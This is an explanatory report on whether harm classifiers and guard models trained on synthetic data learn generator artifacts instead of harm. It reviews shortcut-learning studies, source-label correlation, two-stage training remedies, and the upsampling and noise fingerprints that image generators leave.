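# Do Harm Classifiers Trained on Synthetic Examples Learn Generator Artifacts Instead of Harm?

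## What would it mean for a harm classifier to learn the generator?

A harm classifier is a model that labels an image or a text as harmful or harmless under a written policy that defines what counts as harm. The policy might forbid instructions for building a firearm but allow a news report about a shooting. Online platforms run these classifiers on the pictures and posts that people upload. Chatbot companies run a related kind, called a guard model, to screen the prompts or replies of a language model.

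Many developers now train harm classifiers partly or wholly on synthetic examples, meaning images or texts made by a generative model, because natural examples, such as photographs and human writing, are often hard to get. A classifier trained this way may learn to recognise patterns typical of the generative model's output instead of the harm. It could then do very well in its developer's own tests but miss real photographs of violence and flag harmless pictures because a machine made them.

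### How developers score a classifier

Most harm classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which an item is flagged. Suppose 1,000 posts arrive, 50 of them harmful, and the classifier flags 60, of which 40 are harmful. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 40/60, or 0.67. Recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, is 40/50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.73. Flagging every post would raise recall to 1 but lower F1 to less than 0.10.

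Precision depends on how common harm is among the items tested. The classifier above wrongly flags 20 of 950 harmless posts. On a benchmark of 500 harmful and 500 harmless posts, it would make 400 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones at the same error rates, which would raise its precision to 0.97.

AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold or on the mix of harmful and harmless items, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful item scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

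These figures measure how well the scores separate harmful test items from harmless ones, regardless of what the scores are based on. If every harmful test image came from a generator and every harmless one from a camera, a classifier that could only tell generated images from photographs would reach an AUROC of 1.

### Why developers use synthetic examples

Real harmful examples are rare, and finding them already requires a classifier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran an existing safety classifier over documents from a very large text collection. The classifier rated 4.7% of them as harmful. The researchers checked 975 documents with the top rating, "severe", and confirmed only 2.7% (about 26), so precision for severe harm was about 0.03. Most of the rest were benign documents such as domain registration records, spam and chemical safety sheets. Recall is unknown because the audit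 covered only documents that the classifier had rated as harmful.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, point out that as language models become safer, they produce fewer of the bad replies that a detector needs to learn from. Cost is another reason to use synthetic data, especially for a company with its own rules that no public dataset covers. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, cite the expense of labelled data as their reason for training guard models on synthetic examples alone.

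Labelling also distresses the people who do it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one international company, about 80% of its moderation staff. Almost a quarter scored in the moderate-to-severe range for psychological distress, and 34.4% reported exposure to child sexual abuse material. Moderators who saw distressing content daily had higher distress scores than those who saw it less often. The survey cannot prove that the exposure caused the distress, but the results are consistent with the anxiety, depression and post-traumatic symptoms that Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) describe among moderators in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*.

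Criminal law is the obstacle for child sexual abuse imagery, and using synthetic examples does not avoid it. The US Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Child Pornography* states that federal law prohibits producing, distributing, receiving and possessing such images, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from an actual minor. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) likewise describes creating, possessing or distributing this material as illegal, including when it is AI-generated.

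The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) acknowledged that criminal liability had kept developers from testing whether their own models could produce child abuse images. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since 29 June 2026, opens a narrow exception by letting a minister create defences for authorised testers. It defines their work as testing whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it, and the definition does not mention building a training set for a classifier. The case for synthetic examples is therefore strongest for harms that are rare, costly or upsetting to label, and weakest for child abuse images, where real examples are hardest to obtain lawfully.

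### Artifacts, shortcuts and sources

Suppose someone is learning to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones with flashcards. The cards showing poisonous mushrooms came from a printer that left a faint grey stripe along the edge, and the cards showing edible ones came from a printer that didn't. The learner soon gets every card right by looking at the edge, but still can't tell which mushrooms in the woods are poisonous.

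The stripe stands for a generator artifact, a regularity in an example that comes from the generative model and not from what the example shows or says. In text, an artifact might be a preference for complete, polite sentences. The stripe is also a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not once the classifier is in use. The printer stands for an example's source, which may be a particular generator, camera, website or dataset. Source-label correlation is how well an example's source predicts its label in the training data, and in this box of cards it is perfect. If both printers had made the two kinds of card in the same proportions, the stripe would have been just as visible but would not have helped the learner predict the label.

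### Three ways to build the training set

The simplest design trains the classifier on synthetic harmful examples and natural harmless ones. It is appealing because harmless material is plentiful, so only the harmful examples need a generator. But a classifier can fit this data perfectly by telling the two sources apart, without learning anything about harm. It would then probably miss harmful photographs, which resemble its harmless examples in source, and flag harmless generated images.

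Deshpande and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design. They took four datasets, kept the original harmless examples, and replaced the harmful ones with text that a language model wrote on request. They trained the same kind of classifier on the original and altered versions of each dataset and tested both on the original test examples. AUROC fell from 0.926 to 0.836 for toxic text, from 0.944 to 0.739 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and from 0.768 to 0.620 for replies unfaithful to a source document. It hardly changed for hallucination, or invented facts (0.998 to 0.989). A shortcut would produce losses like these, but the replacement changed the content of the examples as well as their origin, so the losses can't all be attributed to artifacts. The hallucination result suggests that the design does not always fail badly.

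A second design makes both classes synthetic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model from the company Astroware AI, uses this design, with about 1.26 million prompts, 35% of them harmful. The developers gave each narrow type of harmful request a harmless counterpart on the same topic and in similar vocabulary, so that only the user's intent differed. Knowing that a generator wrote a prompt then helps very little in predicting its label. But any production step that treats the two classes differently can still leave cues that predict the label. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers fixed this by translating both classes.

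This design can also fail when the classes match perfectly, because the classifier may learn a boundary that works less well on prompts people write than on tidy generated ones. The HaloGuard developers warn that a classifier trained on overly clean prompts "learns artifacts of generation rather than the safety policy". They give this as a reason for modelling their prompts on the style of real ones, not as a measured result.

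A drop in accuracy from synthetic to human test data is weak evidence by itself that a classifier has learned its generator. Mazza and Levi trained guard models on synthetic examples of both classes and tested them on a synthetic set and a human-curated one. Their best model's accuracy fell from 0.98 on the synthetic set to 0.87 on the human-curated one for a rule about disclosing employees' locations, and from 0.99 to 0.89 for a rule on health content. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell more, from 0.97 to 0.82 and from 0.97 to 0.85, even though it had no training on their synthetic examples. The human-curated cases were probably harder, or their labels less consistent.

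The third design, which is common in current practice, mixes synthetic and natural examples in both classes. For *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), for example, Google's ShieldGemma Team combined generated images with 120,000 images from the web. Mixing helps only to the extent that the proportion of synthetic examples is similar in both classes. If 900 of 1,000 harmful examples were synthetic, but only 100 of 1,000 harmless ones were, a classifier could be right 90% of the time using only the source of each example.

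Even a small share of synthetic data can cause the same problem in one part of a dataset. *Baszta* (2026) reports on a Polish safety classifier whose training set has 26,248 rows, of which 1,294 (4.9%) are synthetic. All the synthetic rows are harmful requests written as commands to a model, whereas most of the natural rows are found text. The developers chose this form because a deployed guard model receives commands. But if the set has few harmless commands, the grammatical form alone becomes a good predictor of harm, and the overall synthetic share of 5% would not reveal this.

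### Four faults behind the same low score

Suppose a classifier trained on generated pictures of violence detects 95 of 100 harmful images in a synthetic test set, but only 60 of 100 harmful photographs. Reliance on generator artifacts would explain the drop, but so would three other faults, each with a different remedy.

The training content may be narrow or stereotyped. A generator asked for violence may repeatedly draw street fights and guns but never a bruised arm in a kitchen. The classifier then learns about harm, but only its most obvious forms. The HaloGuard developers observe that broad instructions yield a few prototypical cases, which is one reason they divided their policy into 2,940 subcategories. More varied pictures from the same generator would help with this problem but would not remove the generator's artifacts.

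Wrong labels are another possibility. A generator does not always produce what the developer requested, so a label copied from the request can be wrong. In HaloGuard's translation work, a model refused in Swahili to translate a prompt. An English-language filter missed the refusal, which entered the data as a harmless example. Test sets also contain labeling errors. The HaloGuard developers reviewed 1,420 of their guard model's apparent failures and concluded that most of the supposedly missed harms were mislabeled in the benchmarks.

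However, they judged those labels by their own policy, and the last fault is that the test set may use a different definition of harm. *CourtGuard* (2026), a study of guard models that adapt to new policies, changed some benchmark labels to fit its own policy but stressed that this did not make the originals wrong. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), one language model applied several definitions of the same harm categories to 392 conversations. For non-violent crime, any two definitions led to different labels for between 20.9% and 58.7% of conversations, depending on the pair. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also finds such inconsistency across public benchmarks, with more of it for prompts than for replies. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which combines seven safety benchmarks, chose not to force them into one policy.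 A classifier's score may therefore drop between two benchmarks because their definitions of harm differ, even if the source of the examples has no effect.

### The question in testable form

A classifier relies on artifacts if its score changes when only the source of an example changes and the harm stays the same.

Suppose a policy forbids both a photograph of a stabbing and a generated image of the same scene. If the threshold is 0.5 and the classifier gives the photograph 0.35 and the generated image 0.90, the source has determined which one is flagged. Likewise, if a photographed picnic scored 0.05 and a generated one 0.55, the source would have caused a false alarm. The other three faults would not produce this gap. A classifier trained only on street fights would miss the bruised arm in both versions, and a mistaken label or a different policy would affect both equally.

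Changing the source of an example without changing the harm is difficult. A rewrite can soften a threat, and a generated copy of a photograph can change the injuries or the faces. The HaloGuard developers had this problem with translations and, for most languages, used a second model to reject versions that weakened the original request. Under some policies, the source is also part of the harm. A rule against deceptive images may treat a fabricated picture of a politician differently from a real photograph of the same scene, in which case a change in score would be correct. The test therefore needs a policy under which the source doesn't affect the right answer.

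## When does a classifier rely on where an example came from?

If a classifier gives a photograph of a stabbing a lower score than a generated copy, the source of its training examples must have helped predict their labels, and the network must have learned to use it. Counting how many examples in each class came from a generator shows whether the first condition holds. The second depends on how neural networks learn, which also explains why a classifier may use the source even when the harm itself would predict the label better.

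### Why training favours an easy feature

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned location. It could also have separated the training pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Any of these rules would work on a test set with the same layout, so that test can't show which one a network has learned.

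They also describe a medical case that is closer to harm classification. A network learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, the source of a scan was correlated with its label.

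The training objective is part of the reason. Most classifiers learn by reducing a loss called cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Once an easy feature has made the loss small, further training does little to make the model learn a harder one. Geirhos and colleagues add that the standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, also favours simple functions, and does so more strongly at high learning rates. Collecting more data rarely helps, because a larger dataset usually contains the same regularities.

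Testing this requires a definition of "simple". In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. If all harmful examples have a positive value and all harmless ones a negative value, the boundary needs one piece. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, it needs four.

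One experiment stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half revealed the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles didn't affect it. The vehicles were learnable too, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only vehicles to learn from.

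In a second experiment, on artificial numerical data, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and each complex feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still used only the simple feature and stayed at about 95% accuracy, even after a search over four training settings. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. Shah and colleagues also proved that a small network trained on a stylised dataset comes to rely almost entirely on the simple feature. Two common ways of making networks more robust, averaging several networks and training on deliberately perturbed examples, did not solve the problem.

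Earlier researchers built artificial datasets like these because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature, and artificial data made the features easy to specify, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Harm and generator artifacts can't be separated like two halves of an image, and nobody can count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to recognise a threat. The experiments show that a network can ignore a better feature, but they don't measure how often a harm classifier will.

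In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built datasets in which one feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a second was less reliable but had a stronger signal. When that signal was strong enough, deep networks relied on the second feature more than on the more reliable one. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer was enough to produce it, and adding more layers increased it. In an image version of the experiment, a network relied more on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one was more predictive.

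An artifact may run through a whole image or every sentence of a text, while the evidence of harm may be a small wound or a single phrase. In such cases, the artifact's larger size makes it easier for the classifier to detect than the harm. The strength of these artifacts depends on the generator.

### How much the source can shift a score

Suppose that 95% of the harmful training examples are synthetic, but only 5% of the harmless ones are. A rule that flags every synthetic example is then 95% accurate on the training data.

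A real classifier would probably combine the source with other evidence. The convenient scale for this is the log-odds of harm, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. In the example, a synthetic origin is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common among harmful examples as among harmless ones, so it adds ln(19), or about 2.9, to the log-odds. A natural origin subtracts the same amount. (This assumes that, within each class, the source is unrelated to the rest of the evidence.)

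Suppose the content of a harmful photograph would alone justify a score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. Its natural origin divides the odds by 19, which lowers the score to 0.32. A generated copy would score 0.99. A generated picture of a picnic whose content alone would justify 0.10 would score 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses the harmful photograph and flags the picnic, even though its assessment of the content is correct in both cases.

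Training produces these adjustments because they make the classifier more accurate on the training data. They help most when the content is ambiguous, so the statistical incentive to use the source is strongest for borderline categories of harm.

The two shares can vary independently. A developer with too few harmful examples may add generated ones to that class and almost none to the harmless class. The table shows the same calculation for several mixtures.

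| Synthetic share of harmful examples | Synthetic share of harmless examples | Score of a harmful photograph (0.90 on content alone) | Score of a harmless generated image (0.10 on content alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With shares of 50% and 5%, the photograph's score falls only slightly, but the harmless generated image crosses the threshold. A developer who tested only on photographs would conclude that the synthetic examples had done almost no damage.

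Suppose a platform uses the bare source rule, and 30% of its items are generated and are no more likely than others to be harmful. The rule flags 30% of the harmful items and 30% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 items, 50 of them harmful, it catches 15 harmful items and wrongly flags 285 harmless ones. Its precision is 0.05, the same as flagging at random, and its AUROC is 0.5.

The rule flags nothing when given only photographs, so its recall is zero. But if 5% of the photographs were harmful, its accuracy on them would be 95%, the same as in training. A developer who reported only accuracy could miss that the rule catches none of the harmful photographs.

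### Varying the correlation

In *Synthetic Simplicity*, Raja Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks behave like this, using handwritten digits and heart scans. They controlled the source-label correlation with a parameter, alpha, which set both the real share of the first class and the synthetic share of the second. At alpha = 1, the first class was all real and the second all synthetic. At alpha = 0 it was the other way round, and at 0.5 each class was half real and half synthetic. If the first class is harmless and the second harmful, the 95% and 5% mixture corresponds to alpha = 0.95.

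For the digits, a small network learned to tell 2 from 4 using 6,000 training images of each. For the scans, an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, learned to tell two-chamber ultrasound views of the heart from four-chamber views using 400 training images of each. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, made the synthetic images. For each of the four combinations of class and source, the test sets contained 1,000 digit images and 100 scans.

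At alpha = 1, the heart network was trained only on real two-chamber views and synthetic four-chamber views. It did well on new images of these kinds, but its accuracy was nearly zero on synthetic two-chamber views and real four-chamber views, where guessing would have given 50%. The network labeled almost every real image as two-chamber and almost every synthetic image as four-chamber, regardless of which view the image showed. At alpha = 0, it failed on the opposite combinations, and the digits showed a similar trend.

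Around alpha = 0.5, small changes in the mixture had little effect on accuracy. The log-odds calculation may explain why. In this design, the source's contribution to the log-odds is ln(alpha/(1 − alpha)), which is 0 at 0.5, about 0.4 at 0.6 and about 0.8 at 0.7. It reaches 2.9 at 0.95 and grows without limit as alpha approaches 1.

Accuracy fell more abruptly for the heart scans than for the digits. Raja Babu and colleagues suggest that a harder task makes a network rely more on the easy feature. That would be a problem for harm classification, which often depends on context and intent. But the heart scan experiment also used one-fifteenth as many training images, a different network and a different generator, so the comparison can't show whether difficulty caused the difference. Both experiments were small, and neither task involved a policy that people might dispute.

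In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the strength of the correlation in a much larger dataset, using image compression instead of a generator. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then varied the probability that an image received its class's setting instead of a random one, and trained a 50-layer network on each version of the dataset.

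Weak correlations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary test images, but strong ones caused a clear loss. But accuracy rose on test images that the researchers had compressed in the same class-specific way as the training images. A developer who tested only on those compressed images would have thought the classifier was improving.

All the networks detected compression in their early layers. The deeper layers lost some of this information in the network trained on the original images, but kept and strengthened it when compression was strongly correlated with class. Networks trained with the compression shortcut also became better at recognising resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not tied to the classes. A classifier that learns one low-level trace may therefore become more sensitive to others.

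### Equal shares can still hide a shortcut

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) shows why giving harmful and harmless examples the same synthetic share may not be enough when the natural examples are skewed.

In their example, a dataset has 95 photographs of landbirds on land and 5 on water, and 95 of waterbirds on water and 5 on land. A classifier could do well by using the background. To prevent this, the developer adds 90 generated images of landbirds on water and 90 of waterbirds on land. Each kind of bird now appears equally often on each background and has the same number of generated images, so neither the background alone nor the source alone predicts the kind of bird.

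A rule that uses only the background and the image's source (generated or photographed) correctly classifies 370 of the 380 training images as landbirds or waterbirds. For example, a generated bird on water is always a landbird, while a photographed bird on water is nearly always a waterbird.

If most harmful photographs show a gun and most harmless ones don't, a careful developer may generate harmless pictures with guns and harmful pictures without them. The classifier could then learn that a gun means harm in a photograph and no harm in a generated image. Comparing the share of synthetic images in each class would not reveal the problem.

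Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding synthetic images cannot remove this kind of correlation. Let Y be the label, B the skewed attribute (here the background) and G the source. Suppose one background is more common than another in one class and less common in a second class. Then for every way of adding synthetic images to the dataset,

P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y),

which means that the pair of attribute and source always carries some information about the label.

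This is because the real part of the dataset stays biased. Background and source together would carry no information about the type of bird only if the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds were the same in every combination of the two. That ratio is 95 to 5 in real photographs with land backgrounds and 5 to 95 in those with water backgrounds. Generated images belong to other combinations, so adding them cannot change either ratio.

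The theorem describes counts in a dataset. It doesn't predict what a network will learn from them or how large the resulting error will be, and the pair is useful only to a model that can tell the sources apart. The theorem also assumes that the natural examples are fixed, so it doesn't apply if a developer discards photographs until the backgrounds are balanced. It also doesn't apply if the natural examples were balanced from the start or if the developer trains only on synthetic examples.

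### Training on one source at a time

As a remedy, Qraitem and colleagues propose training the network first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the photographs. Within each stage, every image has the same kind of source, so the source can't predict the label.

The tests used two datasets of faces and one of animals. In each class, between 90% and 99.9% of the photographs shared one value of the skewed attribute, such as an indoor background. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and attribute. Two-stage training improved on earlier methods by up to 20%.

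On the animal photographs, a network trained without generated images reached a worst-group accuracy of 30.6%. Adding a balanced set of generated images raised this to 48.9%, and using generated images to fill in the rare combinations raised it to 59.5%. The two-stage method reached 72.6%. Balancing the generated images used in the first stage also helped. On one of the face datasets, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% after pretraining on balanced images and 69.6% after pretraining on images with the same skew as the photographs.

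These gains don't prove that artifacts caused the weaker results from mixing. Qraitem and colleagues also reversed the stages, training on photographs first and generated images second. This order keeps the sources apart just as well, but it reached only 59.6%, about the same as the better mixing method. They think the reversed network overfitted to the generated images. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on photographs last, since the test images are photographs.

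A later medical experiment supports the idea that the training schedule matters. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compares two training schedules that use 40,000 synthetic images. One mixes them with 500 real images in a single round. The other starts with the synthetic images and then moves to 585 real ones. The two-stage version did better, and the researchers attribute the gain to the schedule because the data were nearly the same.

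The second stage uses the skewed photographs, so it can bring back the original skew. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) tries to limit this by freezing the network after the first stage and retraining only its last layer on real images. *AIM-Fair* (2025) starts with a network trained on real data and fine-tunes it on balanced synthetic data, updating only the parameters that respond more to differences between groups than to the change from real to synthetic data. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) adds a training penalty based on which parts of a synthetic example belong to which label.

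When a harm classifier is trained in two stages, the second stage needs natural examples of both classes, but developers usually turn to synthetic data because they are short of harmful ones. A few hundred may be enough, if the medical result carries over. If the second stage uses only harmless photographs, the network could learn to treat every photograph as harmless.

### Do large pretrained models take the same shortcut?

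Developers now often build harm classifiers on large models pretrained on vast numbers of images or texts. Such a model can recognise a knife or a threat before it sees any harm labels, which makes harm easier to detect and might reduce the classifier's reliance on an example's source as a shortcut. But pretraining may also make the source easier to detect.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the output. With encoders trained to match images to captions, such as CLIP, the classifier could identify the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy.

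These traces also affected how well encoders matched images by content. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each encoder to find the matching photograph from the other camera. One encoder was nearly perfect when the wrong options came from a different type of camera than the query photograph, but fell below 85% when they came from the same type. Encoders trained on images without captions or labels were generally less sensitive to the type of camera. A developer who adds a small harm classifier to a CLIP-type encoder may therefore start with features that separate some sources, and even a linear classifier will use those features if they predict the label.

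*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the synthetic-data shortcut in large pretrained models, although its task was describing everyday photographs. To balance the number of men and women in a training set, the researchers masked the person in each photograph and had a generative model paint in someone of the other gender (inpainting). Because the original photographs showed more men, more of the inpainted images showed women.

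The researchers inpainted a randomly chosen body part in each test photograph to see whether models had learned to associate inpainting with women. Both versions of the test set contained 2.3 men for every woman. The table shows the ratio of men to women that each model predicted after training on the mixture of original and inpainted images. The last column shows the change for models trained only on inpainted images of both genders.

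| Model | Predicted ratio, original test images | Predicted ratio, inpainted test images | Change after mixed training | Change after all-inpainted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 59.5% | 5.3% |
| Swin-T | 3.2 | 0.6 | 81.3% | 4.8% |
| ClipCap | 2.5 | 0.8 | 68.0% | 5.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 21.7% | 5.6% |

The small changes in the last column are good evidence that the effect depended on whether inpainting predicted gender in training, and not simply on inpainting making people look more feminine. The correlation was probably moderate. If the training photographs had the same ratio of men to women as the test set, about 70% of the images of women and 30% of the images of men were inpainted. That corresponds to an alpha of 0.7, well short of the extremes at which the heart-scan network failed.

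BLIP-2, which combines an image encoder with a large language model, shifted least. Its pretraining may have protected it somewhat, but the four models differ in design and task as well as in pretraining, so the comparison can't show that size helps. A newer architecture doesn't guarantee protection either. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compares three types of network on small image datasets with artificial shortcuts, and finds that vision transformers, which many current image models use, relied on the shortcuts most. When Qraitem and colleagues repeated one of their face experiments with a vision transformer, mixing the sources gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.1% or 64.9%, depending on the method, compared with 82.8% for two-stage training.

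Other tests from 2025 and 2026 find that large models rely on shortcuts, but the cues are not generator artifacts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns from real images and reports that even the strongest models often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples somewhat reduced overall performance but helped the models with patterns they had not seen, so synthetic data can weaken shortcuts as well as create them.

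In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three language models on four text classification tasks, including CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. They then removed the weaker components of the weight changes from fine-tuning. On CivilComments, this cut the performance gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The models had evidently learned both the task and a shortcut that was partly separable from it, though Sun and Troitskii call their evidence preliminary.

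A model can also use a shortcut alongside real understanding on one dataset and in place of some of that understanding on another. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies models that answer questions about video clips. During fine-tuning, these models learned to guess answers from the wording of the questions and options, regardless of the amount of data or the underlying model. On one benchmark, a fine-tuned model relied more than before on both the video and the wording. On another, which had a question format absent from the model's training, it relied more on the wording and less on the video. Its accuracy without the video rose by 17 points, while its accuracy with the video did not improve.

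## What traces do image generators leave, and do detectors recognise new generators?

A harm classifier can use an image's source as a shortcut only if the generator leaves traces that a network can detect. Whether the shortcut also works for other generators depends on how similar their traces are. Most of the evidence on both points comes from generated-image detectors, classifiers that decide whether a generative model made an image, regardless of its content.

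### How enlarging an image leaves a pattern

Many image generators start with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps to the size of the finished picture. Each enlargement, or upsampling step, adds pixels that the generator has to fill in. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, work this way. They are called adversarial because their training pits a network that makes images against a second network trained to tell those images from real ones.

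*Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) shows that the two most common upsampling methods both insert a zero after every pixel, then apply a filter that spreads the neighbouring values into the gaps. For example, inserting zeros into a row of four equally grey pixels, 4 4 4 4, gives 4 0 4 0 4 0 4 0. This is a steady value of 2 plus a stripe, absent from the original row, that alternates between +2 and −2.

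If the filter copies each value into the next gap at full strength, the row becomes eight 4s and the stripe disappears. But in one of the two methods, the network learns its filter during training, and that filter may not cancel the stripe. A filter that copied at 80% strength would produce 4, 3.2, 4, 3.2 and so on, leaving a faint stripe in an area that should be flat. In a two-dimensional image, stripes in both directions form a checkerboard.

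The same thing happens to rows that aren't flat. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves, and its spectrum lists the strength of each wave. Zhang and colleagues prove that inserting zeros copies the whole spectrum into the higher frequencies. If X(k) is the spectrum of a row of N pixels and X′(k) is the spectrum of the row with zeros, then

X′(k) = X(k) and X′(k + N) = X(k), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

The table works this out for the row 5 3 1 3. The column for 0 cycles gives the total brightness, and the other columns give the strength of waves that go up and down once, twice and so on along the row. A row of four pixels can hold waves of at most two cycles, and a row of eight can hold waves of at most four.

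| Row of pixels | 0 cycles | 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 3 cycles | 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 3 1 3 (original) | 12 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| 5 0 3 0 1 0 3 0 (zeros inserted) | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 5 3 3 1 1 3 3 (gaps filled by copying) | 24 | 7.4 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |

Inserting the zeros repeats the original strengths in reverse order at the high frequencies. Copying each pixel into its gap removes the largest part of this duplicate. But a three-cycle wave remains, at 41% of the strength of the one-cycle wave it duplicates, and appears as the steps in 5 5 3 3 1 1 3 3. A stronger filter would remove more of this wave but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, would also blur the picture.

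Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, tested whether upsampling causes the patterns found in GAN images. They trained the same GAN three times on bedroom photographs, changing only the upsampling filter. The artifacts in the spectrum weakened as the filter became wider and smoother, which is good evidence that upsampling causes them.

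They also showed that the artifacts are easy to detect. A linear classifier given raw pixels distinguished GAN faces from photographs with 75.8% accuracy, and one given the images' spectra could separate them completely.

Developers can reduce these traces. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, describes a proposal by Durall and colleagues to penalise a generator during training when the spectrum of its images differs from that of real images.

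### Diffusion models and camera noise

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. In a latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, these steps take place on a small compressed grid, which a separate network called the decoder then enlarges into an image. These models therefore also use upsampling. With an enlargement factor of 8, for example, a grid of 64 by 64 becomes a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

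To look for traces, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, borrowed a method for identifying individual cameras, which also leave a characteristic pattern in their pictures. They ran each image through a filter that removes noise and subtracted the result from the original. This removes most of the scene and leaves a noise residual, R. They treated each residual as the sum of a fixed fingerprint F, which is the same for every image from that generator, and random noise W:

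R = F + W.

Averaging many residuals shrinks the random part but leaves F unchanged. With 1,000 images, as in this study, the random part shrinks by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000.

The averaged residuals of every GAN examined had strong peaks in the spectrum, meaning they contained a pattern repeating at regular intervals. So did those of three diffusion models, GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. The peaks were much weaker for two others, ADM and DALL-E 2. A pattern that appears in an average of 1,000 images may not be easy to see in a single one, but the generators with the weakest peaks were also the hardest to detect.

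*Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) linked the position of the peaks to the decoder by comparing three similar latent diffusion models. In two of them, the decoder enlarged the grid by a factor of 4, and the peaks lay at multiples of 1/4 of a cycle per pixel. In the third, the factor was 8, and the peaks lay at multiples of 1/8.

If the enlarging network leaves the trace, it should leave the same trace on a photograph passed through it. Zhang and colleagues had already used this idea with GANs. They built a network with the same kind of upsampling as CycleGAN, a GAN that turns pictures of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras. They trained it to reproduce photographs. The copies looked almost the same as the originals but carried upsampling artifacts.

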